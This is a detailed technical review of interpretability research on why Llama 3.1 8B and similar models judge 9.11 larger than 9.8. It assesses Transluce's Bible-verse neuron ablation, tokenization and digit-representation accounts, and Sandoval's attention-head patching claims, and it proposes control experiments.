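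Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, draw a related distinction between information that neurons encode and information that a model uses. In their experiments on grammatical properties such as gender and number, the two overlapped but were not the same. A neuron might therefore encode that 9:11 is a possible verse reference but contribute to the comparison in some unrelated way.

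The phrase "Bible verses" is ambiguous, since it could mean a subject or a way of writing numbers. One of the Neuronpedia features for verse references has a second automatic label, "religious texts". It is easy to see why a feature for numbered passages would disturb a comparison of decimals, but not obvious why a feature for religion would. A feature for numbered passages might also respond equally to software versions. Researchers could settle this for the 500 neurons by measuring their activations on verse references, software versions, section numbers, clock times, prices and sermons that contain no numbers.

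### How reliable steering by labelled features is

One response to polysemantic neurons is to steer with sparse autoencoder features instead. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, and its results suggest that the features are more specific than neurons. They are still not specific enough for their labels to be trusted without checking.

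Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features from Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to the model family in Transluce's study. Some had the expected effect. Raising a coffee feature changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. But another feature, labeled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for exposure to hazards responded to exposure in photography, and a Morocco feature responded to other words containing "mor".

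Under the polysemantic reading, the verse neurons are mislabeled in a similar way, because the label names a subject while the feature partly follows the spelling. Ronge and colleagues looked for telling examples rather than sampling at random, so their results give no error rate. They also found that steering early layers tended to make the output chaotic, while steering late layers often had little effect.

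In a broader study, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that steering can work consistently, but only when the layer and strength are chosen carefully. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris by adding a direction to their activations. They counted steering as successful if a concept's direction made the model favour that concept over a control concept, the control's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. With one fixed layer and strength, success rates across five Qwen3 models ranged from 25% to 88%. When they chose both settings on one group of concepts and tested them on another, the rates ranged from 71% to 100%.

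Wu and colleagues had less success with single neurons. Increasing the activation of the neuron most selective for a concept damaged the text without introducing the concept. Much of that selectivity also came from choosing and testing neurons on the same examples. When they tested one representative model on new examples, the separation between a neuron's responses to its concept and to other text fell from about 6 to about 2 (in a measure based on standard deviations). Transluce avoids relying on any single neuron by using 500, but the gain could depend on that number. Results for 50, 200 and 1,000 neurons would show whether it does.

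Better feature labels seem to help steering. On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Google's Gemma 2 by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, instead of asking a language model to describe them. Steering with these features worked nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a light form of retraining. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best-matching features and tuned the strength for each one, so the result is weak evidence of how well a feature picked by searching automatic descriptions would work.

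Telling the model what to do still worked better than steering on this benchmark. The same comparison is missing for Monitor's repair. If adding "treat these as decimal numbers" to the question corrected more than the net 269 answers corrected by the ablation, there would be little reason to use the ablation as a repair, though it might still be useful for studying the error.

### Fresh questions, side effects and replication

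A more specific test would use pairs such as 212.8 and 212.11. These can't be dates, and they can't be real verse references because no book of the Bible has more than 150 chapters. If memories of particular verses or dates cause the errors, Llama should make fewer errors on these pairs, and switching off the verse neurons should help less. If Llama instead treats the digits after the point as a whole number, the size of the number before the point should matter little. Equal error rates would weaken the verse explanation but not refute it, because Llama could have learned the format of verse references generally enough to apply it to chapter 212.

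Transluce identified Bible verses as the best concept and measured its effect on the same 1,280 questions. Because the gain is so large, this probably exaggerates it only slightly for these questions, but the result doesn't show whether the gain would hold for questions of another form. Transluce could choose the concept and the number of neurons on one set of questions and report accuracy on another. The new questions should also include new wordings and decimal parts outside the original ranges, such as those in 9.3 and 9.25.

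Testing the model on other tasks would show what else the ablation removes. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", and setting 500 neurons to zero is a blunter intervention than changing one feature. Useful tests would include arithmetic, dates, ordinary conversation and the one-digit comparisons that Llama originally got entirely right.

If Transluce is right, the ablation should also make Llama worse at saying whether Genesis 9:8 or Genesis 9:11 comes later, because the neurons supposedly provide that order. If Llama answers such questions as well as before while its decimal comparisons improve, the 500 neurons probably contribute something other than verse order.

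Two years after Monitor's release, there appears to be no published replication of the Bible-verse result. The "berry" correction in the comment on Transluce's launch letter involved different neurons and a single question, and the later repair in attention heads doesn't test the verse neurons either. A replication could use the same model and tools, which are public. Running the original 1,280 questions on the verse neurons and 320 matched control sets would take only about 410,000 short answers from a small model.

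## Reading the digits after the point as a whole number

A model that reads the digits after the point as a whole number will judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, even if it associates neither number with a Bible verse or a date. Any language model has learned from page numbers, prices, lists and much other text that 11 comes after 8. The link between 9.11 and a verse of Matthew is much more specialized, so the whole-number reading is the simpler explanation.

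Schoolchildren make the same mistake. Research on how pupils learn decimals describes a common stage at which they carry over a rule from whole numbers and take the longer decimal to be larger. They think 0.25 is larger than 0.3, for example, because 25 is more than 3. Other pupils know that hundredths are smaller than tenths and conclude that the shorter decimal is always larger. They get 9.8 and 9.11 right for the wrong reason, then get 9.8 and 9.85 wrong. The same bias could explain Transluce's gain. The comparison with children is limited, because children learn whole numbers years before decimals, while a model's training data mixes both with dates, verses and software releases.

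Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answer in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* fits this explanation. The reply starts with how to compare decimal numbers, so the model was already treating the two figures as decimals when it compared 11 with 8. But a model can also write a reason that fits an answer it was already likely to give, so one reply is weak evidence of the cause.

### How Llama 3.1 splits 9.8 and 9.11

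A popular explanation for this error is tokenization. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) attributes errors like this one largely to tokenizers breaking numbers into fragments that carry no information about place value. In Ni's version of the explanation, the model compares only the last token of each number.

Llama 3.1 splits 9.8 and 9.11 into three tokens each, with "8" and "11" at the end. The documentation for PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* gives the rule for Llama 3, which puts at most three digits in a piece and separates them from punctuation. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, checked that model directly and found that it groups digits in threes from the left and puts any one or two left over in a final group. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, confirms that Llama 3 has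 single tokens for two-digit numbers such as 10. All the numbers in Transluce's test have three tokens, so a difference in token count can't explain the errors.

The split alone doesn't explain them either. Ni describes the model as comparing token IDs, but these are only labels that the model uses to look up vectors. Llama 3's ID for "9" is 24 and its ID for "10" is 605, according to Cacioli. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) gives an example in which a tokenizer of the same kind splits −32.7914 into five tokens, including "791" with ID 26234 and "4" with ID 19. The tokenization account therefore needs a second step, in which the vector for "11" represents eleven and the model fails to adjust it for its place after the decimal point.

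*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme* describes this problem for large whole numbers. A tokenizer may split 100400 into "100" and "400", and nothing in the first token marks it as hundreds of thousands, just as nothing in the token "8" after a decimal point marks it as eight tenths. The paper proposes labeling each group of three digits with its magnitude, on both sides of the decimal point.

Ni also blames irregular splitting, in which a tokenizer might keep 12345 whole but cut 12346 in two. Older tokenizers did do this. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes one with a token for 710 but none for 711. But Llama 3.1 splits numbers by a fixed rule and still makes the error, so the error doesn't require irregular splitting.

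The mistake doesn't require a single token for "11" either. Cacioli reports that Qwen2.5-7B encodes two-digit numbers as two tokens, so it would have received the end of 9.11 as "1" and "1". It still wrote that 11 is greater than 8. A single token may nevertheless make the mistake easier to make.

Comparing finished models doesn't show how much the tokenizer contributes. Ni found that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at least 90% accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did, and attributes the difference to their tokenizers, but these models also differ in size, training data and much else. A fair test would train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. Changing an existing model's tokenizer is no substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried this during fine-tuning, none of their configurations matched the unmodified model.

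### Digits instead of quantities

Models might also make the error because of how they represent numbers internally. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit separately. Most of their evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model that Transluce studied.

If a model stored 833 as one slightly noisy quantity, its errors should be near misses such as 831 or 834. Levy and Geva first tested this by giving Llama 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, so for a total of 833, an error such as 633 or 823 was more typical than 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

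Whole-number comparisons showed a similar pattern. Levy and Geva asked Llama for the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It got 6% wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. The model made the most errors on numbers at least 100 apart, which should be the easiest if it compares quantities.

Levy and Geva then trained probes on the model's activations. Each probe looks for one digit t as a point on a circle:

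circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The researchers fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, which has a separate token for each digit. Probes for digits in most other bases were right no more than about 20% of the time. A probe for the whole value, which used 2,000 points on one circle, was right less than 1% of the time.

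They also changed these digit representations to test whether the model uses them. They gave Llama prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, flipped the activations along the two directions that the probe had found for one digit. This moves the digit halfway round its circle, which adds 5 to it modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should produce 325.

| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to the intended number |
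|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes cases where the digit changed but was one away from its target. Interventions produced the exact target far more often than the 0.1% expected from substituting a random number, and more often than a similar intervention on a single line of values (under 1%). The digit representations therefore affect the output. But most interventions missed the exact target, and Levy and Geva accept that the model may also have other representations.

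Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, cites this work as an explanation for the 9.11 error. It explains only part of it, because comparing decimals digit by digit gives the right answer. The first digits after the point are 8 and 1, and 8 is larger. To go wrong, a model must line the digits up badly:

| Alignment | 9.8 | 9.11 | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right, as for whole numbers | 08 | 11 | 9.11 |
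| From the decimal point | 80 | 11 | 9.8 |

Llama's tokens could lead it to align the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers. The probes found a tens digit and a units digit in the representation of a number like 11. If the same representation appears after a decimal point, the 8 in 9.8 is in the units place and the first 1 in 9.11 is in the tens place, so a procedure that works for whole numbers picks 9.11 as the larger number. Levy and Geva expected their result to extend to fractions but tested only whole numbers, so applying it to decimals is an inference.

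Counting digits would lead to the same mistake, since a whole number with more digits is always larger. Cacioli found that models represent one-digit and two-digit numbers as somewhat separate groups. He embedded the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences and measured the distances between their representations in six models. In the main analysis, a formula with an extra gap between 9 and 10 fitted these distances better than a smooth logarithmic scale at every layer of every model. In Llama 3 8B Instruct the improvement was small (a best correlation of 0.940 instead of 0.921), but it was much larger at the boundary between 99 and 100 (0.676 instead of 0.442). Each of Transluce's pairs has one number from 6 to 9 and one from 10 to 13, so they all cross the boundary between 9 and 10. However, Cacioli measured distances between whole numbers, and distance doesn't determine which number a model will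 call larger.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against a purely digit-based view. Its probe combines many waves of different lengths, whereas Levy and Geva used one circle at a time. On numbers held out of its training, the probe recovered exact values up to 999 from six models, with more than 90% accuracy in most cases. Levy and Geva's failure to recover whole values may therefore be due more to their probe than to the models. But a model could represent every token precisely and still treat the decimal part as a whole number, because the value of the token "11" is eleven, while comparing 9.11 with 9.8 requires eleven hundredths.

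### Numbers judged partly as strings

The clearest evidence that Llama 3.1 8B itself mixes numeric and non-numeric signals comes from *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each number is a single token in these models, so differences in how numbers are split into tokens could not affect the ratings.

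They compared the ratings with two measures. One is numeric distance on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The other is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1. They also repeated the test with each number inside "int()" or "str()", the programming terms for an integer and a string of characters. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each measure accounts for, averaged across the models.

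| Prompt | Numeric distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| "int()" | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| "str()" | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Labelling the numbers as integers weakened the influence of spelling but did not remove it. Marjieh and colleagues found a similar mix of numeric distance and spelling inside Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe to predict numeric distance from the model's activations, and its predictions correlated at 0.92 with numeric distance and at 0.39 with edit distance.

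Spelling also appeared to affect a practical choice. The researchers asked which test tube had a concentration closest to 785 parts per million, with 685 and 791 as the options. The right answer is 791, but 685 differs from the target by only one character. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly on 37% of such questions and on 47% of those with five-digit numbers, where it did little better than chance. GPT-4o's error rates were 0.02% and 0.41%. Because the wrong option always looked more like the target, these errors could reflect either a preference for similar spelling or ordinary confusion. A control in which both options had the same edit distance from the target would help distinguish the two.

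This supports the view that the Bible isn't needed to explain the errors, since the same small model makes many mistakes about concentrations of a chemical, where dates and verses have no obvious role. But it doesn't explain why the model picks 9.11, because edit distance measures how similar two strings are and doesn't order them. A model that sorted the two strings alphabetically would get the question right, because 8 comes after 1 and so "9.8" comes after "9.11".

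### Pairs that separate the explanations

The usual examples can't show which explanation is correct, because dates, verses, versions and whole numbers all put 9.11 after 9.8.

Models often compare 9.8 and 9.11 correctly after adding a zero to make 9.80, as in the reply printed in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*. This also doesn't show whether they were reading the digits after the point as a whole number. That reading would explain the improvement, because 80 is greater than 11. But the zero also makes the number look less like a date or a Bible verse, since September has no 80th day and no ninth chapter in the Bible has 80 verses.

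Other pairs do distinguish between some of the explanations. In the table below, "none" means that at least one of the two strings has no such reading.

| Pair | Larger decimal | Later date | Later verse | Later version, or larger by whole-number reading | More digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 45.8 and 45.11 | 45.8 | None | 45.11 | 45.11 | 45.11 |
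| 180.8 and 180.11 | 180.8 | None | None | 180.11 | 180.11 |
| 9.8 and 9.75 | 9.8 | None | None | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 9.8 and 9.95 | 9.95 | None | None | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| 9.8 and 9.03 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.03 |

The pair 180.8 and 180.11 serves the same purpose as 212.8 and 212.11, suggested earlier, and 45.8 and 45.11 helps separate the effect of dates from that of verses. If dates cause many of the errors, Llama should do better on 45.8 and 45.11 than on 9.8 and 9.11. If verses cause them, it should improve only on 180.8 and 180.11. Because 180 is a less common start for a decimal than 9, researchers would also need to check that Llama can compare 180.3 with 180.8. The pair 9.8 and 9.75 avoids that problem by keeping the familiar 9.

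A right answer on 9.8 and 9.95 is weak evidence on its own that a model compares decimals correctly, because comparing 95 with 8 also gives the right answer. Like 9.8 and 9.85, the pair is mainly useful for detecting a bias towards shorter decimals after an ablation. The last pair distinguishes two forms of the whole-number explanation, because comparing 3 with 8 gives the right answer and counting digits gives the wrong one.

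Transluce's questions could test the date explanation. In 128 of the 1,280, the part before the point is at least 13 and the longer number ends in .13, so that number can't be a date in either order. A lower error rate on these 128 questions than on similar ones would suggest that associations with dates contribute to the errors, but Transluce's accuracy figures combine all 1,280 questions. The 128 questions can't test the Bible explanation because they all match real verses.

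One small published test counts against a general whole-number reading. Sandoval found that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25, in the same format in which it failed on 9.8 and 9.11. A model that always compared the decimal parts as whole numbers would get all three pairs wrong. The first and last pairs count equally against the other explanations, because 8.12 and 3.25 could also be dates or verses. Transluce's baseline of 55% also suggests that the whole-number reading, if present, is only one of several competing signals.

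### Prompts that state the context

No pair of numbers can show whether a model is reading them as software versions or reading the digits after the point as a whole number. Software developers compare the part of a version number after the point as a whole number, so both readings put any two numbers in the same order. Changing the words around the numbers might show which reading the model is using.

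Researchers could ask Llama to compare the same pairs without a label and then "as decimal numbers", "as prices in dollars", "as software versions" and "as Bible verses". If associations with versions or verses interfere because the unlabeled question is ambiguous, adding "as decimal numbers" should remove most of the errors. If Llama already treats the figures as decimals but compares them wrongly, as many pupils do, the label should make little difference.

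The evidence is mixed on whether these errors come from competition between contexts or from a faulty procedure. TechNode reported that chatbots corrected themselves when users added "in terms of numerical value", which suggests the first. Qwen2.5-7B used the phrase "decimal numbers" in its reply and still answered incorrectly, which suggests the second. Marjieh and colleagues ran a much larger and more systematic test with "int()" and "str()" labels, but they used only whole numbers and asked about similarity rather than size.

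Testing Llama in German could help separate the possible causes, because German uses a comma in decimals and Bible references (9,11) but a full stop in dates and software versions. If Llama makes the error just as often in German, dates and versions become less likely causes, but it could still be confusing decimals with Bible verses or reading the decimal digits as a whole number.

### Where the whole-number reading might come from

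Supporters of the association account can reasonably reply that a model has to learn the whole-number reading from something. Ordinary counting teaches it that 11 is greater than 8, but text that treats the digits after a point as a whole number is a narrower category, made up largely of dates, verses, versions and section numbers. A model trained on such text could learn one general procedure for all of these and sometimes apply it to decimals.

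Marjieh and colleagues suggest that a model might first classify a number by type, then select operations suited to that type. A model that classified 1 and 2 as strings, for example, might add them to get 12. With 9.8 and 9.11, the verse neurons might help classify the figures as numbered passages, and a later step would then compare 8 and 11 as whole numbers. The two explanations would then describe successive steps of the same process. Marjieh and colleagues leave the causal link between types and errors to future work.

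A useful first experiment would be to switch off the verse neurons and repeat the questions in the table. If accuracy rises as much on 180.8 and 180.11 as on 45.8 and 45.11, and the rise isn't due to a bias towards shorter decimals, the neurons may contribute to a general procedure for reading the digits after the point as a whole number.

Activation patching could then test where the procedure comes from. Researchers could record Llama's activations at "11" when it answers whether version 9.8 or 9.11 is later, and again when it answers whether 8 or 11 is larger. They would then copy each set into a decimal question that Llama gets right. If only the activations from the version question produce the error, the error depends on the version format. If the activations from the whole-number question also produce it, the ordinary value of 11 is enough to cause it.

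The most direct test would be to train small models from scratch on two collections of text with the same whole numbers and decimals, one of them without dates, verses, versions or section numbers written with a point. If the two models make the error equally often, they don't need the associations to learn it. If the error nearly disappears in the model trained without such text, the whole-number reading comes mainly from that text, and removing only the verses would show how much the Bible contributes. Both models would first have to compare decimals like 9.3 and 9.8 reliably, because a model that can't would get 9.8 and 9.11 wrong for reasons unrelated to either explanation.

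## The same error under different prompt formats

Another way to look for the cause of the error is to keep 9.8 and 9.11 and change only the text around them. Sandoval, of New York University, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Transluce studied, and reports that whether the model answers correctly depends only on the prompt's format. That claim is plausible and easy to test. Sandoval also claims to have found and repaired the mechanism behind this effect, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

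### Three prompts for one question

Sandoval asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats, 1,000 times each:

| Format | Prompt | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The question inside Meta's markers for a user's turn, then a marker that opens the model's reply | 95% or 100% |
| Question and answer | "Q: Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" and, on a new line, "A:" | 100% |
| Simple | "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:" | 0% |

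The paper gives both figures for the chat format in different places. The last two prompts differ by only a few characters, so a complete reversal between them would be remarkable. It would also make Transluce's 55% baseline harder to interpret, because that figure is an average over two question templates. Llama scores of 90% with one template and 20% with the other would also average 55%.

To see where the formats diverge, Sandoval used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the vector at an earlier layer. This shows which token would be most likely if the model stopped there. At layer 25 of 32, the most likely token under the simple prompt was "9", with a probability of 22.2% (one figure caption gives 58.5% instead). Under the question-and-answer prompt, it was "both", at 36.5%, and "9" had a probability of only 0.3%.

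Sandoval treats a high probability for "9" as evidence that the model will answer correctly. But "9" is the first token of both 9.8 and 9.11, so its probability shows only that the model is about to output one of the two numbers. The difference between the scores of "8" and "11" after "9." would have been more informative.

### Copying attention at layer 10

Sandoval then tried activation patching, copying activations from the successful simple run into the failing question-and-answer run. Copying a whole layer's activations at or around layer 25 made the model write strings of slashes and "php". When he copied only the attention part of layer 10 and let the feed-forward part process the result as usual, the model answered correctly in all 1,000 runs. The same method at layers 6 to 9 still produced the error or ambiguous answers, and at layers 11 to 28 it produced the error. Copying in the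 opposite direction at layer 10 made the model fail on the simple prompt every time.

Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval reports that copying any eight or more of the 16 even-numbered heads always repaired the answer, while copying seven or fewer, or any set of odd-numbered heads, never did. Sandoval also reports that partial copying worked only when at least 60% of the attention pattern came from the simple run. That 60% is a share of the pattern, and the paper includes no test of overall performance, but NYU Tandon's notice about the work describes a "60% accuracy improvement" without harm to overall performance.

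At first Sandoval suspected that the format's own tokens, such as the markers in the chat template, were taking up too much attention. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing prompts and 59.4% in working ones. But the error remained when this share was set at various levels between 40% and 60%, so Sandoval treats the difference as a symptom.

The explanation that replaced it uses features from a sparse autoencoder. Some features at layer 10 seem to detect a question-and-answer format, and Sandoval found two of them about 1.5 and 1.6 times as active in the failing format. Others seem to compare magnitudes or handle decimals. The two formats share 16 of their 20 most active features at this layer, but only two of 20 at layer 7. Sandoval therefore argues that both formats rely on much the same features at layer 10, but that the format features outweigh the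 numerical ones in the failing format. Copying attention from the simple run restores the numerical features.

Sandoval did not raise or lower any of these features to see whether the answer changed, and acknowledges that their labels rest on activations alone. The paper labels features 25523 and 22441 as format detectors at layer 10, but an appendix describes features with the same numbers at layer 13 as numerical, with almost the same increases in activation. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so a feature's number has no meaning outside its layer. Neuronpedia's *LLAMA3.1-8B · 19-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K · 25523*, for example, describes feature 25523 at layer 19 as responding to organizations, locations and notable figures. The formats also share 16 of their top 20 features at layer 31, so the amount of overlap can't explain why only layer 10 allows a repair.

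### Failed repairs with "hijacker" neurons

Sandoval also tried to repair the error by changing neurons, as Transluce had done, but chose them by a different method. For each of the roughly 129,000 neurons in layers 7 to 15, Sandoval computed

score = activation in the failing chat prompt − activation in the successful prompt

at the last token of the prompt. The eight neurons with the highest scores became the "hijacker" neurons, on the hypothesis that the chat format over-activates them and so disturbs the comparison.

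In the ablation experiment, Sandoval set all eight neurons to the same value, trying values from 0 to −5 in steps of 0.25. The model generated 20 replies at each value, and Sandoval counted the wrong answers and the incoherent ones. As a control, Sandoval repeated the procedure with eight random neurons from the same layers. The paper treats repairs of individual components as failures, but it reports this experiment's error rates only in a graph.

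Steering the same eight neurons failed completely. Sandoval moved each one towards its activation in the successful run:

new activation = failing activation + α × (successful activation − failing activation)

The success rate was zero for α from 0 to 10. At α = 1 this formula gives every neuron the activation it had in the successful run, and larger values push it further in the same direction. So these eight neurons alone can't account for the difference between the formats.

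Sandoval draws the much stronger conclusion that the neurons behind the error are also necessary for correct comparisons, so suppressing the error must also damage correct answers ("irremediable entanglement"). But if the eight neurons were that important, steering them strongly should have disrupted the model's answers, and the paper reports no such disruption. A simpler explanation is that Sandoval chose the wrong neurons.

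The selection method makes this likely because it picks neurons whose activation changes between prompts, whether or not they affect the answer. It also compares the prompts at their last tokens, which are a line break after the reply marker in the chat prompt and a colon in the successful prompt. A neuron that distinguishes line breaks from colons could score highly even if it had nothing to do with decimals. Attribution, which Transluce used, would have ranked such a neuron low unless it also affected the answer.

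The differences in activation were also small. Sandoval used the open-source version of Monitor to list neurons active on the tokens of "9.11" in the simple and chat formats. Nine of the ten neurons listed were more active in the chat format, but by no more than 0.12. The most active of them rose only from 1.68 to 1.80. For steering, the paper calls a difference of 0.064 in one neuron meaningful and a difference of 0.113 in another too small to be effective.

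With the same code, Sandoval found a group of neurons in layers 28 to 31 that responded to decimal points and comparison words in either format. The paper doesn't give Monitor's descriptions of these neurons, so it is unclear whether any of them relate to Bible verses or dates. It also doesn't report an attempt to switch off the Bible-verse neurons. The failed repairs therefore don't contradict the result from Transluce, which chose 500 neurons by their descriptions and tested many different pairs. But they show that finding neurons whose activity differs between a right and a wrong run is not enough to repair the error.

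### One question asked a thousand times

Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, so it always chose the token with the highest score. The same prompt then gives the same reply each time, apart from rare rounding differences in the hardware, which Sandoval tried to avoid by processing one prompt at a time. A thousand runs of one prompt therefore count as one observation. Sandoval reports a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair's success rate, calculated as if the runs were 1,000 independent questions. For one success on one question, a standard interval is 2.5% to 100%.

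These settings make some of the results hard to understand. The chat format should have produced an error rate of either 0% or 100%, not 95%. An appendix reports similar tests of six models, each with ten runs at temperature zero. Ten runs can give only multiples of 10%, but five of the 12 error rates in the table are 5%, 25%, 85% or 95%. In the same table, instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, lowers the error rate of a small Gemma model from 85% to 10% and raises that of Llama 3.1 8B from 95% to 100%. Because some of these rates don't fit the reported number of runs, neither change is good evidence about instruction tuning.

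Sandoval tested only five pairs of numbers. Llama got three of them right even in the question-and-answer format, which left only two errors to repair. The repair always worked on the pair 9.8 and 9.11 and never on 10.9 and 10.11. Yet Sandoval claims in the main text that the repair works whenever the error appears, and in an appendix that it succeeded on four pairs out of five. Those four seem to include the three that Llama had already answered correctly.

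Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the tokenizer treats two-digit numbers differently. This is unlikely, because Llama splits both 9.11 and 10.11 into three tokens. A better explanation is that Sandoval may not have had a successful run to copy from, since the paper marks the simple format's answer on that pair as "unclear".

In all five pairs, the larger number has fewer digits after the decimal point. Neither these pairs nor Transluce's 1,280 questions can therefore rule out a bias towards the shorter decimal.

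The paper also contradicts itself about what Sandoval did:

- An appendix prints the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the successful one, although the main text reports that it failed every time. It is therefore unclear which successful prompt Sandoval used to find the hijacker neurons.
- The introduction states that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller set has even partial success. Later the paper reports that eight are enough. One figure even has single even-numbered heads succeeding, while a table gives single heads a success rate of zero.
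- Some passages describe copying the output of the attention heads, and others describe copying their attention weights.

The last contradiction matters because, if Sandoval copied the outputs, the failing run received information from the successful run, possibly including the answer. Copying only the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from each earlier one, would have changed where the heads drew information from, but all of it would still have come from the failing prompt.

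### Why a head's number should carry no meaning

The most surprising claim is that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones do something else. The way a layer combines its heads makes this very unlikely. Each head computes its own result, and the layer adds the results together:

attention output = head₀ + head₁ + … + head₃₁

Here each term includes the head's own output weights. Swapping two heads, with all their weights, reorders the terms but leaves their sum unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) derives this result for standard attention, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same property. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes such a swap as only a relabeling of the heads.

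In Llama, each group of four consecutive heads shares some attention weights, which limits which heads can change places. The claim still fails because heads within a group can swap. Exchanging heads 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on through the layer would make every even-numbered head odd-numbered, and the model would give exactly the same answers.

Training doesn't obviously explain the pattern either, since all heads start with random weights and learn by the same rule, regardless of their index. The pattern could arise by accident in one trained model, but if 16 of the 32 heads specialized in comparing numbers and their positions were random, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about one in 600 million. A mistake in the code that selects and copies heads is more likely, though nobody appears to have published a check of that code.

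Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, provides some direct evidence against Sandoval's broader claim that transformers, the type of network behind these models, organize their work by even and odd heads. Quirke switched off heads in three models to find which mattered for different kinds of question. For questions about digits, including comparisons of magnitude, the top-ranked head in Llama 3 8B Instruct was an odd-numbered one, head 19 in layer 28. This is an earlier version of the model Sandoval studied and a different layer, so it doesn't directly test Sandoval's result at layer 10.

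The explanation for the threshold of eight heads is also inconsistent with the paper's own results. According to the paper, a correct comparison needs five numerical features to be active, and each even-numbered head contributes to two or three of them, so that eight heads guarantee all five features but seven guarantee only four. If any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough to activate a given feature, then at most seven heads do not contribute to it, and a set of seven can miss it only if it consists of exactly those heads. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail, but the paper reports that all of them do.

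It is also doubtful that Sandoval ran the full experiment the paper describes. The experiment tests every combination of even-numbered heads and every combination of odd-numbered heads, 131,070 in total. At 50 runs each, that is more than 6.5 million runs, but the paper reports four to five hours of computing time for all its experiments. This leaves less than three milliseconds per run, far too little for a model of this size processing one prompt at a time.

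Sandoval posted the paper as a preprint on August 26, 2025. As of October 2026, it appears to have no published replication or critique, and no later version appears to have corrected these problems.

### Controls for copying between prompts

Even a reliable repair at layer 10 would not show what the copied attention contained. Quirke's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to add or subtract clock times, illustrates why. Switching off five heads harmed the answers, and restoring the original activations of the most important one within the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The repair alone does not show that this head carries the operation (addition or subtraction), though that would be a natural conclusion.

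Quirke tested this by copying the head's activations from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Copying them from another subtraction question raised it even more, by 1.34, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

The same kind of control would be easy to add to Sandoval's experiment. Researchers could copy layer 10's attention from "Which is bigger: 2 or 7? Answer:" into the failing question about 9.8 and 9.11. If this also produced 9.8, the copied activations would be carrying something about the format, and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 would have to happen elsewhere. They could also copy from "Which is smaller: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:" to test whether the activations carry the answer itself.

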